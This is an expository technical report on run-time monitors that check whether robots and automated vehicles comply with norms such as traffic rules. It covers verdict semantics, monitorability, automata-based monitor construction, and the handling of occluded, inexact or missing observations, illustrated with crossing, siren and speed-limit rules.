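# Checking whether robots and vehicles comply with norms at run time when information is incomplete

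## Norms, observations and verdicts

A run-time compliance monitor is a program that observes a robot or vehicle while it operates and reports whether its behaviour complies with a set of norms. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits some behaviour under stated conditions, as traffic rules do. Computer scientists usually treat this monitoring as part of runtime verification, the study of programs that check a running system against a formal specification. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several machines or programs act independently, call it norm monitoring. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Monitoring norms*, distinguish legal, social, moral and rational norms. Traffic rules are legal norms. A legislature issues them, an executive body enforces them, and an engineer can start from their formal text.

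On a real street, the monitor lacks the complete and exact record of events that would make its task fairly mechanical. A parked van may hide half of a crossing, the measured speed may be slightly off, a radio message may arrive two seconds late, and the drive is still in progress. The monitor therefore often cannot tell whether the vehicle complied with a norm, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in deciding what it should report in such cases.

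### What the monitor takes in and what it puts out

The monitor needs the norm in a form that a program can evaluate, usually a formula in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. It also needs a trace, the sequence of observations it receives while the vehicle drives. The trace differs from the run, which is what actually happened at each step, whether or not anyone observed it. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, models the difference as a function that deletes from each step the facts the observer cannot see. If a hidden error occurs at the second step of a run, the trace shows an ordinary second step.

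A vehicle also needs a world model, a current estimate of its surroundings that it builds from sensors and maps. Cameras deliver pixels, but a norm about crossings concerns pedestrians, so the world model has to translate between them. Any error in the world model carries over to the monitor. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, study a monitor of this kind, which has to infer safety-relevant quantities from images, and test it on a benchmark with pedestrians at a crossroads.

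A monitor outputs a verdict for each norm. The simplest monitors have two verdicts, true and false. Most have a third, often written "?", for cases where the available information is not enough to decide, and a few have four or five, according to Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*. This report uses satisfied, violated and inconclusive, where inconclusive means that the information fits both compliance and violation. A monitor in the strict sense only reports verdicts, while programs that also block or alter the offending behaviour belong to a neighbouring field, runtime enforcement.

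Run-time checking differs from proving a design correct beforehand. In model checking, the best-known method of proving this, an engineer writes a model S of the system and an algorithm determines whether the specification holds on every possible execution of S. A successful proof covers drives that nobody has made yet. But S has to describe the pedestrians and other drivers as well as the vehicle, and the number of possible states grows very quickly. Bollig adds that a model that leaves the environment open may include executions that could never happen, so a failed proof may be misleading. Sometimes a proof is impossible because, as Dastani and colleagues note, the program code is unavailable.

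A monitor does not need a complete model, because it examines only the run that is taking place. Its conclusions therefore apply only to that run. Finding no violation on one drive does not show that the next will comply, so Taleb and colleagues recommend monitoring for finding faults, not for establishing that a system is free of them. Monitoring and offline analysis also work together, since engineers commonly analyse a specification offline to build the monitor that later runs online.

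### The parts of a norm

Most traffic rules have the same few parts: a condition under which the rule applies, an obligation or a prohibition, the content (what the vehicle must or must not do), and often a deadline. *ProbGuard* (2025), which describes a monitor for software agents and automated vehicles, gives a traffic-light law with these parts. When the light has turned green and no obstacle is in the way, the vehicle must start moving within 100 time units.

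Prohibitions can also have a time window. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) gives a banking example in which a customer who makes a transaction of more than $2,000 must not make another for three days. The time limit here is how long the prohibition lasts, whereas in the traffic-light law it is how long the vehicle may take.

Three temporal operators are enough to write down the rules that follow.

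- "Always", written G (for "globally"). G p is true at a given moment if p holds at that moment and at every later one.
- "Eventually", written F (for "finally"). F p is true if p holds now or at some later moment, however distant.
- "Within 10 seconds", written F[0,10]. F[0,10] p is true if p holds at some moment between now and 10 seconds from now.

The first two belong to linear temporal logic, and the version with a time interval belongs to its extension, metric temporal logic. G and F can each be defined from the other, since "always p" means the same as "not eventually not p". An arrow means "if … then", and a statement with an arrow counts as true whenever its condition is false.

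Suppose now that a single vehicle drives through a city under three rules.

| Rule | Condition | Type and content | Time limit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A pedestrian is on the crossing | Prohibition: entering the crossing | None | G(ped → not enter) |
| R2 | An emergency vehicle approaches | Obligation: clearing the lane | 10 s | G(siren → F[0,10] clear) |
| R3 | None | Prohibition: exceeding 50 km/h | None | G(v ≤ 50) |

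R1 applies separately to each pedestrian at each crossing, and each such occasion is a norm instance. When nobody is on the crossing, "ped" is false and the rule holds trivially. Because R1 uses the word "enter", a vehicle that is already on the crossing when a pedestrian steps out has not broken the rule.

In R2, "siren" marks the moment an approach begins, so each approach is one norm instance with one deadline. The formula is still cruder than a traffic code, because F[0,10] requires the lane to be clear at only one moment. A vehicle that pulls over at second 8 and returns to the lane at second 9 satisfies it. An engineer who wants the vehicle to stay out of the way has to specify that separately. Unlike the other two, R3 compares a measured quantity with a limit, so one can determine how far the vehicle was from breaking it as well as whether it did.

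Real formalisations are longer than this. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey on automated driving, cites work that expresses interstate and intersection rules in temporal logic, and other work on exceptions to such rules.

Without its 10-second deadline, R2 would become "every siren is eventually followed by a clear lane". *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) explains why no monitor can ever decide a rule of this form, using an example about requests and grants. A monitor cannot report a violation while the vehicle has not moved, because it may still move later. Nor can it report "satisfied" once the vehicle has moved, because the vehicle may fail to clear the lane at the next siren. With the deadline, a monitor that observes everything can report a violation as soon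 as the 10 seconds have passed.

### Five ways in which information falls short

The run may be unfinished when the norms are checked. If the vehicle is still in its lane four seconds after the siren begins, R2 is open because the vehicle still has six seconds to comply. R1 and R3 stay open for longer, because a vehicle that has kept to 50 km/h all morning can still break the limit in the afternoon.

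An observation may be missing or ambiguous. In the standard case for R1, the parked van causes an occlusion, meaning that it blocks the sensor's view of part of the scene, and the world model contains no information about the far half of the crossing. Alternatively, the camera may detect a shape there that could be a person or a bin. The verdict can depend on whether the monitor receives any sign of the gap. Suppose the vehicle clears its lane at second 7, but the message reporting this is lost and no marker records the loss. At second 10, a monitor that treats a missing message as "not clear" will report a violation that never happened. If there had been a marker, the monitor could have returned "inconclusive". Taleb and colleagues found no method in the literature they reviewed that handles unmarked losses, and it is hard to see how a general one could exist.

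A measurement may be inexact. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a temperature sensor that reads 20 degrees with an error of up to half a degree, so the true value may or may not be above 20. For R3, if a speedometer reads 49 km/h with a possible error of 2 km/h, the true speed could be anywhere from 47 to 51 km/h.

Data may arrive late or carry the wrong time. Basin and colleagues designed their method for systems in which messages to the monitor arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. Holding messages back to sort them before checking can delay the report of a violation that some of the held messages already reveal. Timestamps from the sending components help, but only as far as the components' clocks agree. If the siren is stamped 0.0 and the clearing of the lane 10.1, a clock error of a fifth of a second is enough to change the verdict on R2. The verdict on R1 can depend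 on the order of events, which the log does not show if a pedestrian steps onto the crossing and the vehicle enters it within the same tenth of a second.

Finally, it may be unclear which norm or exception applies. R3 presupposes that the limit on this street is 50, but snow may cover a sign that sets it at 30. A police officer may wave the vehicle on in a way that overrides an ordinary rule. A perfect recording of the vehicle's own movements would not remove this kind of uncertainty, because it concerns the norm. Taleb and colleagues divide defective data into eight cases, from a single lost event at a known position to two events in unknown order, and all eight concern the trace. Whether a doubt concerns the norm or the trace depends partly on how the norm is written. One of their sample formulas requires a shutdown ten seconds after an alarm unless someone sounds the all-clear first. Because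 the formula contains the exception, doubt about the all-clear is an ordinary missing observation. The problem is harder when the exception is not in the formula, or when nobody has settled whether it outranks the rule.

### Soundness and completeness

A monitor is sound if it reports "satisfied" or "violated" only when that is true of the run. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, treat soundness as the one requirement that designers may not give up. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that always reports "inconclusive" is sound, though useless. The complementary property is completeness. A monitor is complete for violations if it reports every violation, complete for satisfactions if it reports every case of compliance, and fully complete if it does both.

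What soundness requires under partial information follows from Bollig's definition of a verdict. Take all the runs that are compatible with the trace received so far, including every possible continuation. Then:

- the verdict is "satisfied" if the norm holds on all of these runs;
- the verdict is "violated" if the norm fails on all of them;
- otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

Apply this to the parked van. The vehicle enters the crossing while the van hides the far half. In one compatible run a pedestrian is standing there, in another the crossing is empty, and both produce the same trace. The monitor has only the trace to go on, so it must give the same answer in both cases. "Violated" would be false of the second run. "Satisfied" would be false of the first. A monitor that never guesses has only "inconclusive" left, and no improvement to the algorithm will alter that while the trace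 stays the same. (Whether the entry should count against a vehicle that could not have seen anyone is a separate question from whether it broke R1.)

Missing information does not always matter. If the vehicle had stopped before the crossing, R1 would hold at that moment whether or not a pedestrian was behind the van. Taleb and colleagues report an experiment by Wang and colleagues on recordings that had lost the exact order of some events. Only 15.61 per cent of the traces ended without a conclusive verdict, partly because most of the temporal operators in the tested properties were insensitive to the missing detail. For a vehicle in traffic, the share will depend on how often the missing information concerns facts that the norm mentions. There is reason to expect this to happen often at crossings, where there are both parked vehicles and pedestrians.

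Soundness also depends on the assumption that the set of compatible runs includes the true one. If the data sheet lists a maximum speed error of 2 km/h but the real error is 5 km/h, the monitor may report "satisfied" for a vehicle that was speeding, even though its reasoning is correct.

Completeness is harder to achieve, even with perfect sensors. Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor can be both sound and complete only for trivial norms, those that every run satisfies or that none does. They count finite runs, including the empty one, as runs in their own right. All three rules hold on the empty run because nothing has happened yet, so a complete monitor would have to report "satisfied" before the first observation. Verdicts in their framework are final, meaning that no later information can change them, so this report would be sound only if no possible drive could break the rule. If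 only infinite runs count, some nontrivial norms do have sound and complete monitors. An example is the norm "the headlights are on within five seconds of starting", because the first five seconds determine whether it is satisfied.

In practice designers settle for one half of completeness. For a prohibition that applies for the whole drive, they choose completeness for violations, because a single moment at 60 km/h breaks R3 permanently, but a vehicle that has stayed at 40 km/h so far could still break it later. Amara and colleagues give a test that also covers R2. It uses "until", the operator from which both F and G are defined. A formula of metric temporal logic has a monitor that is sound and complete for violations if every "until" without a time limit is under an odd number of negations. R2 passes because its only operator without a time limit is the G at the front, which means "not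 eventually not", so its "until" is under one negation. Without the deadline, the second "eventually" would have no time limit either, and R2 would fail the test because that operator is under two negations.

These results assume that the monitor sees every relevant event. When messages go missing, completeness must be defined differently. A strict definition would require a verdict as soon as all runs compatible with the received messages agree. Basin and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true at all, a problem that no algorithm solves for metric temporal logic in general. Their own monitors meet a weaker standard. They evaluate the formula piece by piece, carry "unknown" through the evaluation wherever a piece is undetermined, and report every verdict that this procedure yields. For example, no run can satisfy the norm "p always holds, and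 at some point p does not hold", so a fully complete monitor would report a violation immediately, while theirs waits for a message in which p is false. R1, R2 and R3 contain no such contradiction, but a long rulebook might, and an "inconclusive" verdict can then reflect the limits of the computation rather than a gap in the observations.

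## Judging a run that has not finished

Even if the sensors record every fact the norms mention, without error or delay, the monitor still lacks the rest of the drive. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define the verdict as "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the norm, "violated" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. This is the special case of Bollig's definition in which all compatible runs differ only in their future. The continuations include ones that no real vehicle could perform, unless the engineer supplies assumptions that exclude them.

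Once the verdict is "satisfied" or "violated", further observations cannot change it, because every continuation of a longer trace is also a continuation of the shorter one. Correcting the data already in the trace can still overturn the verdict. The method also treats any fact absent from an observation as false. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) consider this unsafe for robots with faulty sensors.

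### Building the monitor

A program cannot try infinitely many continuations one by one, so Bauer and colleagues turn the norm into a finite-state machine before the drive starts. R1, G(ped → not enter), is simple enough to illustrate the whole construction. An observation is "bad" if a pedestrian is on the crossing and the vehicle enters it.

1. Translate the norm and its negation into two Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a diagram of states that reads an infinite run and accepts it if some path through the diagram visits an accepting state infinitely often. For R1, the automaton stays in an accepting state A until a bad observation moves it to B, which is not accepting and has no way out. The automaton for the negation starts in C and can stay there whatever happens. On a bad observation it may also move to D, which is accepting and has no way out either.
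2. Test each state for emptiness, that is, check whether the automaton accepts any infinite run that starts there. A, C and D pass and B fails.
3. Reinterpret both automata as machines that read finite traces, with the states that passed the test as the accepting ones. The automaton for the norm now accepts exactly the traces that can still turn out compliant, and the automaton for the negation accepts those that can still turn out to be violations.
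4. Make both machines deterministic. On a bad observation the negation automaton can stay in C or move to D, so the deterministic version keeps track of the set of states it could be in: {C} before the bad observation, {C, D} afterwards.
5. Run the two machines side by side and attach a verdict to each pair of states. The verdict is "violated" if the norm's machine rejects, "satisfied" if the negation's machine rejects, and "inconclusive" if both accept.

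For R1, this leaves two reachable pairs: (A, {C}), labelled "inconclusive", and (B, {C, D}), labelled "violated". Neither is labelled "satisfied", so this monitor can never report that the vehicle has complied with R1. For larger norms, a standard algorithm then merges equivalent pairs to produce the smallest deterministic machine that gives these verdicts.

In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, because the translation into automata and step 4 can each cause exponential growth. Bauer and colleagues found much smaller monitors in practice. Of the 97 usable formulas they took from a public collection of software specifications, 54 had monitors that could reach a verdict, and for those the number of states was roughly the length of the formula. An engineer can also skip step 4 and let the monitor track the sets of states during the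 drive, which avoids the second exponential growth.

The monitor reports a violation as soon as no continuation can avoid one, however the engineer has worded the formula. Some rival methods depend on the wording because they look for a trace that refutes the formula part by part. For example, an engineer could write R3 as "always, either v ≤ 50 or something impossible eventually happens", which permits the same runs. When the vehicle reaches 60 km/h, a part-by-part monitor reports nothing, because no finite trace can establish that the impossible event will never occur. The automata for the two wordings lead to the same monitor. A drawback, as Bauer and colleagues concede, is that a user may find it harder to see why a reported trace is a violation.

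### The siren rule, second by second

R2 has a deadline, so its monitor needs a clock. Bauer and colleagues extend their construction to a timed logic, but the timed version is harder to build because its automata use clocks that predict when a future event will happen, which the monitor can't know at run time. If the monitor receives one observation per second, a counter is enough for R2. The counter stores the age of the oldest unanswered siren. It doesn't need to track the others, because the oldest siren's deadline expires first and one moment with a clear lane answers all of them. The monitor needs twelve states: one for "no unanswered siren", ten for ages from 0 to 9 seconds, and one for "violated".

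If a siren starts at t = 3 s, the vehicle has until t = 13 s to clear the lane. At t = 8 s it is still in its lane. It moves over at t = 11 s in one continuation of the run and never does in another, so the verdict is "inconclusive". If the lane is still not clear after t = 13 s, every continuation contains the missed deadline, so R2 is permanently violated, even if the vehicle pulls over a second later.

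Now let the vehicle clear the lane at t = 11. Its duty towards this siren is over, and "F[0,10] clear", judged from t = 3, is satisfied for good. R2 as a whole stays inconclusive, because another siren may start at any time and the vehicle may ignore it. It would stay inconclusive after a thousand correctly answered sirens. Suppose a second siren starts at t = 40 and the vehicle does ignore it:

| Time | Event | Siren at 3 s | Siren at 40 s | R2 as a whole |
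|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | Lane not yet clear | Inconclusive | – | Inconclusive |
| 11 s | Vehicle clears the lane | Satisfied | – | Inconclusive |
| 40 s | Second siren starts | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| After 50 s | Lane still not clear | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |

The last column is correct but nearly useless for judging how the vehicle behaved. Until t = 50, it is the same for a vehicle that has just responded to a siren and one that is about to miss its deadline. After t = 50, it shows "violated" for the rest of the drive, however many later sirens the vehicle responds to. A monitor for R2 therefore needs to give a separate verdict for each norm instance. In practice, each siren starts a small monitor for "F[0,10] clear" with its own deadline, and that monitor always reaches a final verdict within ten seconds.

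### Which norms a finite trace can settle

A monitor can declare R2 as a whole violated but never satisfied, though this is not true of every norm. Bauer and colleagues classify trace prefixes by which verdicts remain possible. Every continuation of a bad prefix violates the norm, and every continuation of a good prefix satisfies it. No continuation of an ugly prefix can produce a final verdict, so there is no point in monitoring further. They call a norm monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

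| What a finite trace can show | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Violation only | The speed limit, R3 | G(v ≤ 50) |
| Satisfaction only | The vehicle returns to the depot at some point | F depot |
| Either one | The vehicle does not move until its doors are closed | (not move) U closed |
| Neither | R2 without its deadline | G(siren → F clear) |

The U in the door rule means "until". A vehicle that moves off with its doors open violates the rule, and one that closes them first satisfies it. "Until" also requires the doors to close eventually, so a vehicle that stands forever with open doors violates the rule. No monitor can detect this violation, because at every moment the vehicle could still close its doors.

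Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict always remains possible, and the actual run may never produce one. Bauer and colleagues illustrate this with a formula that can be read as a rule for roadblocks. Until an officer gives a signal, the vehicle may stand still or creep forward, but if no signal ever comes, it must stand still throughout. The rule is monitorable because a signal would satisfy it and driving off at speed before a signal would violate it. If no signal comes, a vehicle that stands still forever complies and one that creeps forever does not, but the monitor returns "inconclusive" at every step for both.

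When an obligation has no deadline, as in the depot rule, the monitor can confirm that the vehicle has returned but can never report that it has failed to. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) addresses the same problem in preventing violations by blocking actions. A program that lets the vehicle wait one more second whenever it could still comply later will let it wait forever. If the program instead forces a return after some fixed time, it in effect adds a deadline that the norm did not contain, and so forbids longer runs that would have complied.

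Norms of the "neither" type are common in at least one field, software design. In the collection that Bauer and colleagues tested, 43 of the 97 formulas produced a monitor with a single state, permanently "inconclusive". The share among traffic rules may well differ. When a traffic rule uses the word "promptly" without a time limit, an engineer who wants to monitor it has to decide how long a vehicle may delay before violating it.

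### Two more verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, split the three-valued monitor's "inconclusive" verdict into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". Their monitor first computes the three-valued verdict and keeps it if it is final. Otherwise it evaluates the norm as if the run had ended with the latest observation. An "eventually" norm then counts as false unless the awaited event has happened, and an "always" norm counts as true unless something has broken it.

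R2 without its deadline now gets sensible verdicts, "presumably violated" while a siren is unanswered and "presumably satisfied" once the lane has been clear. A user who previously saw "inconclusive" for the whole drive can now see whether a duty has yet to be met. The extra verdicts also help when a drive really does end, because there is then no time left to meet a norm that requires something "eventually".

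These verdicts are provisional, and the method does not estimate likelihood, although the word "presumably" suggests that it does. For R2 with its deadline, it returns "presumably violated" at t = 8, when the vehicle has five seconds left and may already be changing lanes. For R3, it returns "presumably satisfied" from the first observation, even if the vehicle is travelling at 49 km/h and accelerating hard.

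In *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL* (2012), Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider found cases in which the provisional verdict is wrong at every step. Suppose a vehicle must answer two kinds of request. Each second, it answers the pending request and a request of the other kind arrives. It answers each request one second after it arrives, so the infinite run complies. But one request is always open, so the verdict at every step is "presumably violated".

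The opposite error is more worrying for a compliance monitor. Suppose a norm requires the vehicle to eventually settle in one lane, left or right, and stay there. A vehicle that changes lanes every second forever violates this norm, but the monitor returns "presumably satisfied" at every step. It evaluates each step as if the run ended there, so the vehicle counts as having settled in its current lane. Nothing in the evaluation records that earlier verdicts relied on the other lane.

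Morgenstern and colleagues fix this by using different provisional verdicts for different classes of formula and by letting the evaluation of "or" depend on earlier observations. They prove that a compliant run receives the wrong provisional verdict only finitely often for norms about settling down, and the right one infinitely often for norms about answering requests. They did not find a single definition that covers all of linear temporal logic, although nearly every formula used in practice falls into one of their classes. Their guarantees also concern only the long run and put no bound on when the errors stop, so a user who reads "presumably satisfied" at t = 8 cannot tell whether this is one of the wrong verdicts. For norms with deadlines, separate verdicts for each instance already show which duties are open without presuming how those duties will turn out.

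### Checking on after a violation

A monitor built by the five steps above stops being informative once it reports a violation. If the vehicle breaks the speed limit in the first minute, the monitor reports R3 as violated for the rest of the run. *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to initial monitoring, in which the monitor always judges the norm from the first moment of the run. In recurrent monitoring, the monitor judges the norm afresh from each new moment, so it can recover after a violation and its output shows when the violation occurred. The paper gives the example of a robot that must not come too close to objects, whose operator wants an alarm at every moment when the robot is too close, not only the first.

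The engineer drops "always" from R3 and checks v ≤ 50 each second. If the vehicle drives at 60 km/h from second 20 to second 25, the monitor returns "violated" for those six seconds and "satisfied" again from second 26.

Without its "always", R2 is siren → F[0,10] clear. Judging this formula at a given second can require observations from the next ten seconds, so the monitor runs with a fixed ten-second delay. At t = 13 it returns the verdict for t = 3, and at t = 14 the verdict for t = 4. All of these verdicts are conclusive, and the monitor's memory use does not grow with the length of the drive. Kallwies and colleagues note that recurrent monitoring can in general require unlimited memory if there is no bound on how far the norm looks ahead. However, the monitor waits the full ten seconds even when the outcome is certain sooner. If the vehicle clears the lane at t = 11, the verdict for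 t = 3 still arrives at t = 13.

Kallwies and colleagues therefore have the monitor return, along with its verdict, a forecast of the minimum and maximum number of steps until an event of interest, such as a crash. The monitor computes this range by searching its states. If the event is a missed siren deadline, the forecast at t = 8 is "at least five seconds, possibly never". Assumptions about the vehicle can narrow the range. If moving over takes at least three seconds and the vehicle has not begun by t = 11, the forecast is exactly two seconds, because the vehicle can no longer meet the deadline. A robot could use the maximum to trigger an emergency stop in time and the minimum to decide that it is safe to accelerate. The paper proves that the constructions are correct but leaves implementing them and testing them on realistic cases to future work.

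Counts of recurrent verdicts can be misleading. Every second without a siren trivially satisfies R2, so if a vehicle ignores the only siren in an hour's drive, 3,599 of the 3,600 verdicts are "satisfied" even though it failed the only duty it had. Counting only the seconds at which a siren starts, which are exactly the norm instances, corrects this. R3 has no triggering condition like this to separate instances, so a convention outside the formula must determine whether six seconds at 60 km/h count as one offence or six.

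## Missing and ambiguous observations

A monitor that treats every unmentioned fact as false works well while its observations are complete, because a full list of what is true also determines what is false. When a sensor fails or something blocks its view, the monitor still treats the facts it could not observe as false, although some of them may be true.

### Reading "not reported" as "false"

Ferrando and Malvone demonstrate the problem with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of waste in a nuclear facility, using a camera to detect cuts in the barrels and a sensor to detect radiation. The rover must not abandon its mission and return to base unless there is gamma radiation: G(not gamma → not return). In the example run, it meets gamma radiation at the first two barrels and turns back at the second, which the rule allows. However, the monitor cannot always distinguish gamma from alpha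 and beta radiation, or a cut from a rust stain, and the trace omits whatever the monitor cannot identify.

| Step | What happened | What the trace mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Barrel 1, cut, gamma | Barrel 1 |
| 2 | Barrel 2, cut, gamma, return | Barrel 2, return |
| 3 | Cut | Nothing |
| 4 | Warning | Warning |

At step 2 a standard monitor finds "return" without "gamma", so it reports a violation that never happened. The monitor also makes the opposite mistake on the same trace. Another property requires that at some point the rover inspects a barrel without a cut and then goes on to the next one. Barrel 1 has a cut, but the trace does not record it, so the monitor reports "satisfied". Ferrando and Malvone point out that the rover's control program could continue because of this verdict and miss the danger.

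If the missing fact would have excused the behaviour or fulfilled a duty, the monitor reports a false violation. If it would have triggered a duty, the monitor may miss a real violation. R1 is prone to missed violations because "ped" is its trigger. When the parked van hides a pedestrian, "ped" never reaches the monitor, and "ped → not enter" evaluates to true whatever the vehicle does. A vehicle with a worse camera would therefore have fewer recorded violations at crossings.

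### Separating "false" from "unknown"

Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact in the monitor's vocabulary with a pair, such as "gamma is true" and "gamma is false". An observation may contain either of these, or neither if the monitor has no information. Facts that the monitor cannot tell apart form a class with a shared symbol. A class is marked true in the trace only if all its members are true, and false only if all are false. For example, there is no radiation at step 0, so the class of alpha, beta and gamma is marked false. At steps 1 and 2 only gamma is present, so the trace contains no value for the class.

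The norm has to use the same vocabulary, so a translation replaces each fact in the formula with the symbol of its class. The monitor then comes from the usual automata construction, with one addition. Because a run can now leave the norm undetermined, a third automaton for such runs joins those for the norm and its negation. The monitor checks which of the three outcomes are still possible and returns one of six verdicts:

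- "satisfied", "violated" or "undefined", if that is the only outcome left;
- "unknown, but never violated" or "unknown, but never satisfied", if only the named outcome has dropped out;
- "unknown", if all three are still possible.

For the return rule, the monitor now reports "unknown, but never satisfied". Later observations cannot fill the gap at step 2, so the monitor can never establish that the rule held throughout, but a clear breach later would still show that it did not. The barrel property gets "unknown, but never violated" because later observations could still show that it was satisfied, but not that it was violated. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever this monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would report the same. The rover's program can also respond to "unknown" by taking another picture, which it would have had no reason to do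 after "satisfied". The demonstration, which uses a single five-step simulated trace, shows that the error can occur and that the method removes it, but not how often standard monitors make it on working robots.

### A monitor that chooses what to see

Sometimes the monitor lacks a fact only because obtaining it would take too many resources. For instance, a robot with a small battery cannot run all its sensors at once. Ferrando and Malvone call a monitor "rational" if it manages its own visibility within such limits. Telling the members of each class apart uses a set amount of resources, and the monitor has a limited supply. In the rover example, telling cuts from rust takes 2 units, telling the types of radiation apart takes 3, and the monitor has 3 units in total.

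The monitor also needs to estimate the value of each class. A scoring function gives each fact a number based on its place in the formula, with zero for facts that the norm does not mention. The value of a class is the sum of its members' scores. Finding the classes with the highest total value that fit the budget is the knapsack problem, for which standard algorithms exist.

An "active" monitor makes this choice once, before the run. A "reactive" monitor chooses again after each time window, after removing the parts of the formula that the run has settled. Ferrando and Malvone compare them on a property of the form "A or B", where A means that the camera never shows a cut one step after the rover was at a barrel, and B means that gamma radiation never occurs at a barrel. A monitor needs evidence against both to report a violation, but the budget does not allow it to watch for both at once.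 With windows of two steps, the reactive monitor first watches for radiation and refutes B at barrel 1, then switches to cuts and refutes A. The active monitor never reaches a conclusive verdict.

The reactive monitor succeeded partly by luck. The two classes had equal payoffs, and a tie-breaking rule favoured radiation because that class has more members. If the order had been reversed, the monitor would have missed the evidence against A.

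Ferrando and Malvone also tested four scoring functions, each on 10,000 random formulas and 100 random traces, for a million checks per function. The function from the rover example produced "undefined" in 1.7 per cent of checks, against 3.0 per cent for a baseline that gives no fact special importance. But its share of conclusive verdicts was almost the same as the baseline's, at 45.3 per cent against 45.1, and the other two functions' shares were slightly lower than the baseline's. Ferrando and Malvone argue that a scoring function matters more when it suits the application, which random formulas cannot show. As with standard monitors, the time to build a monitor grew exponentially with the length of the formula, but the time to process each observation stayed constant.

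### Where three-valued logic misses a verdict

The six verdicts are based on a three-valued logic, which gives each part of a formula the value true, false or unknown and combines the values operator by operator. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. The negation of an unknown is unknown. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it is unknown when A is unknown and B is false.

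Suppose the speed limit is 30 km/h if a pedestrian is near and 50 km/h if not:

(near → v ≤ 30) and (not near → v ≤ 50)

The vehicle drives at 60 km/h, and the monitor has no information about pedestrians. The first bracket has an unknown condition and a false conclusion, so its value is unknown. The second bracket is unknown for the same reason, so the conjunction of the two is also unknown. Yet the vehicle has broken the rule whether or not anyone was near.

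The alternative is to test every run that fits the trace, as in Bollig's definition of a verdict. Two runs fit here, one with a pedestrian near and one without, and the rule fails on both.

| Speed | Pedestrian near | Nobody near | Three-valued logic | Possible-run checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | Complies | Complies | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 40 km/h | Violates | Complies | Unknown | Inconclusive |
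| 60 km/h | Violates | Violates | Unknown | Violated |

Three-valued logic does not detect the violation at 60 km/h because it treats the two occurrences of "near" as separate unknowns, even though one condition must be true when the other is false. An engineer can avoid this problem by rewording the rule as "v ≤ 50, and if a pedestrian is near, v ≤ 30". The first part is then false at 60 km/h, which makes the whole rule false. Both wordings permit the same behaviour, so the result of three-valued logic, like that of part-by-part monitoring, depends on how the rule is worded. Such cases may be hard to find by inspection in a long rulebook.

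Grouping facts into classes can lose information in a similar way. Suppose the rover must give a warning whenever there is radiation of any type. At step 1 of the trace, the radiation class is neither true nor false. By Ferrando and Malvone's definition, this happens only when some members of the class are present and others are absent, so some radiation must be present. Possible-run checking could use this fact, but three-valued logic evaluates the condition as "unknown or unknown or unknown", which is unknown.

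These losses make three-valued logic incomplete, but it remains sound. It is also fast because it evaluates each part of the formula once, however many combinations of unseen facts are possible.

### Checking every run that fits the trace

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, describe a monitor that checks all possible runs. An observation can be any statement about the current step, such as "the vehicle enters the crossing". It can also be "there is a pedestrian or a bin on the far side", which records an ambiguous camera image without deciding what it shows. An observation may also record only that another step has passed.

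The monitor keeps two sets of states. A state describes the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment, together with what the norm still requires. One set contains the states that the system could be in on a run that satisfies the norm, and the other contains those it could be in on a run that violates it. Each new observation triggers the same steps:

1. Replace every state in both sets with all the states that could follow it.
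2. Delete the states that contradict the observation, and those from which no run of the required sort can continue.
3. Report "inconclusive" if both sets still have members, "violated" if only the violating set does, and "satisfied" if only the satisfying set does.

Checking possible runs also allows a later observation to settle an earlier doubt, but only in some systems. Bollig compares several systems with an error that the observer cannot see. In one, a visible signal always follows the error two steps later, so the observer can infer the error. In another, the signal always comes but may take arbitrarily long. In a third, the visible behaviour is the same with and without the error, so the observer can never detect it. Similarly, a pedestrian hidden by the van may walk out from behind it just after the vehicle has entered the crossing. If the pedestrian turns back behind the van instead,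 the monitor may never receive any sign that someone was there.

### How assumptions sharpen a verdict

The first step of the procedure requires some information about which states can follow which. Without it, the monitor has to treat every sequence of states as possible, including one in which a pedestrian vanishes from one moment to the next. Cimatti and colleagues let the engineer supply this information as an assumption, which may be a detailed model of the system or a single constraint.

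Suppose the camera shows a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing at t = 0. At t = 1 s a bus blocks the view, and at t = 2 s the vehicle enters the crossing. Suppose also that nobody can leave the crossing less than 3 seconds after stepping onto it.

| Time | Event | Possible without the assumption | Possible with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Pedestrian steps on | On the crossing | On the crossing |
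| 1 s | Bus blocks the view | On the crossing or gone | On the crossing |
| 2 s | Vehicle enters | On the crossing or gone | On the crossing |
| Verdict on R1 | | Inconclusive | Violated |

Without the assumption, the pedestrian may have left, so a compliant run still fits the trace. The assumption excludes that run. If the vehicle had entered at t = 4 s, the verdict would have been "inconclusive" with or without the assumption, because the pedestrian could have left by then.

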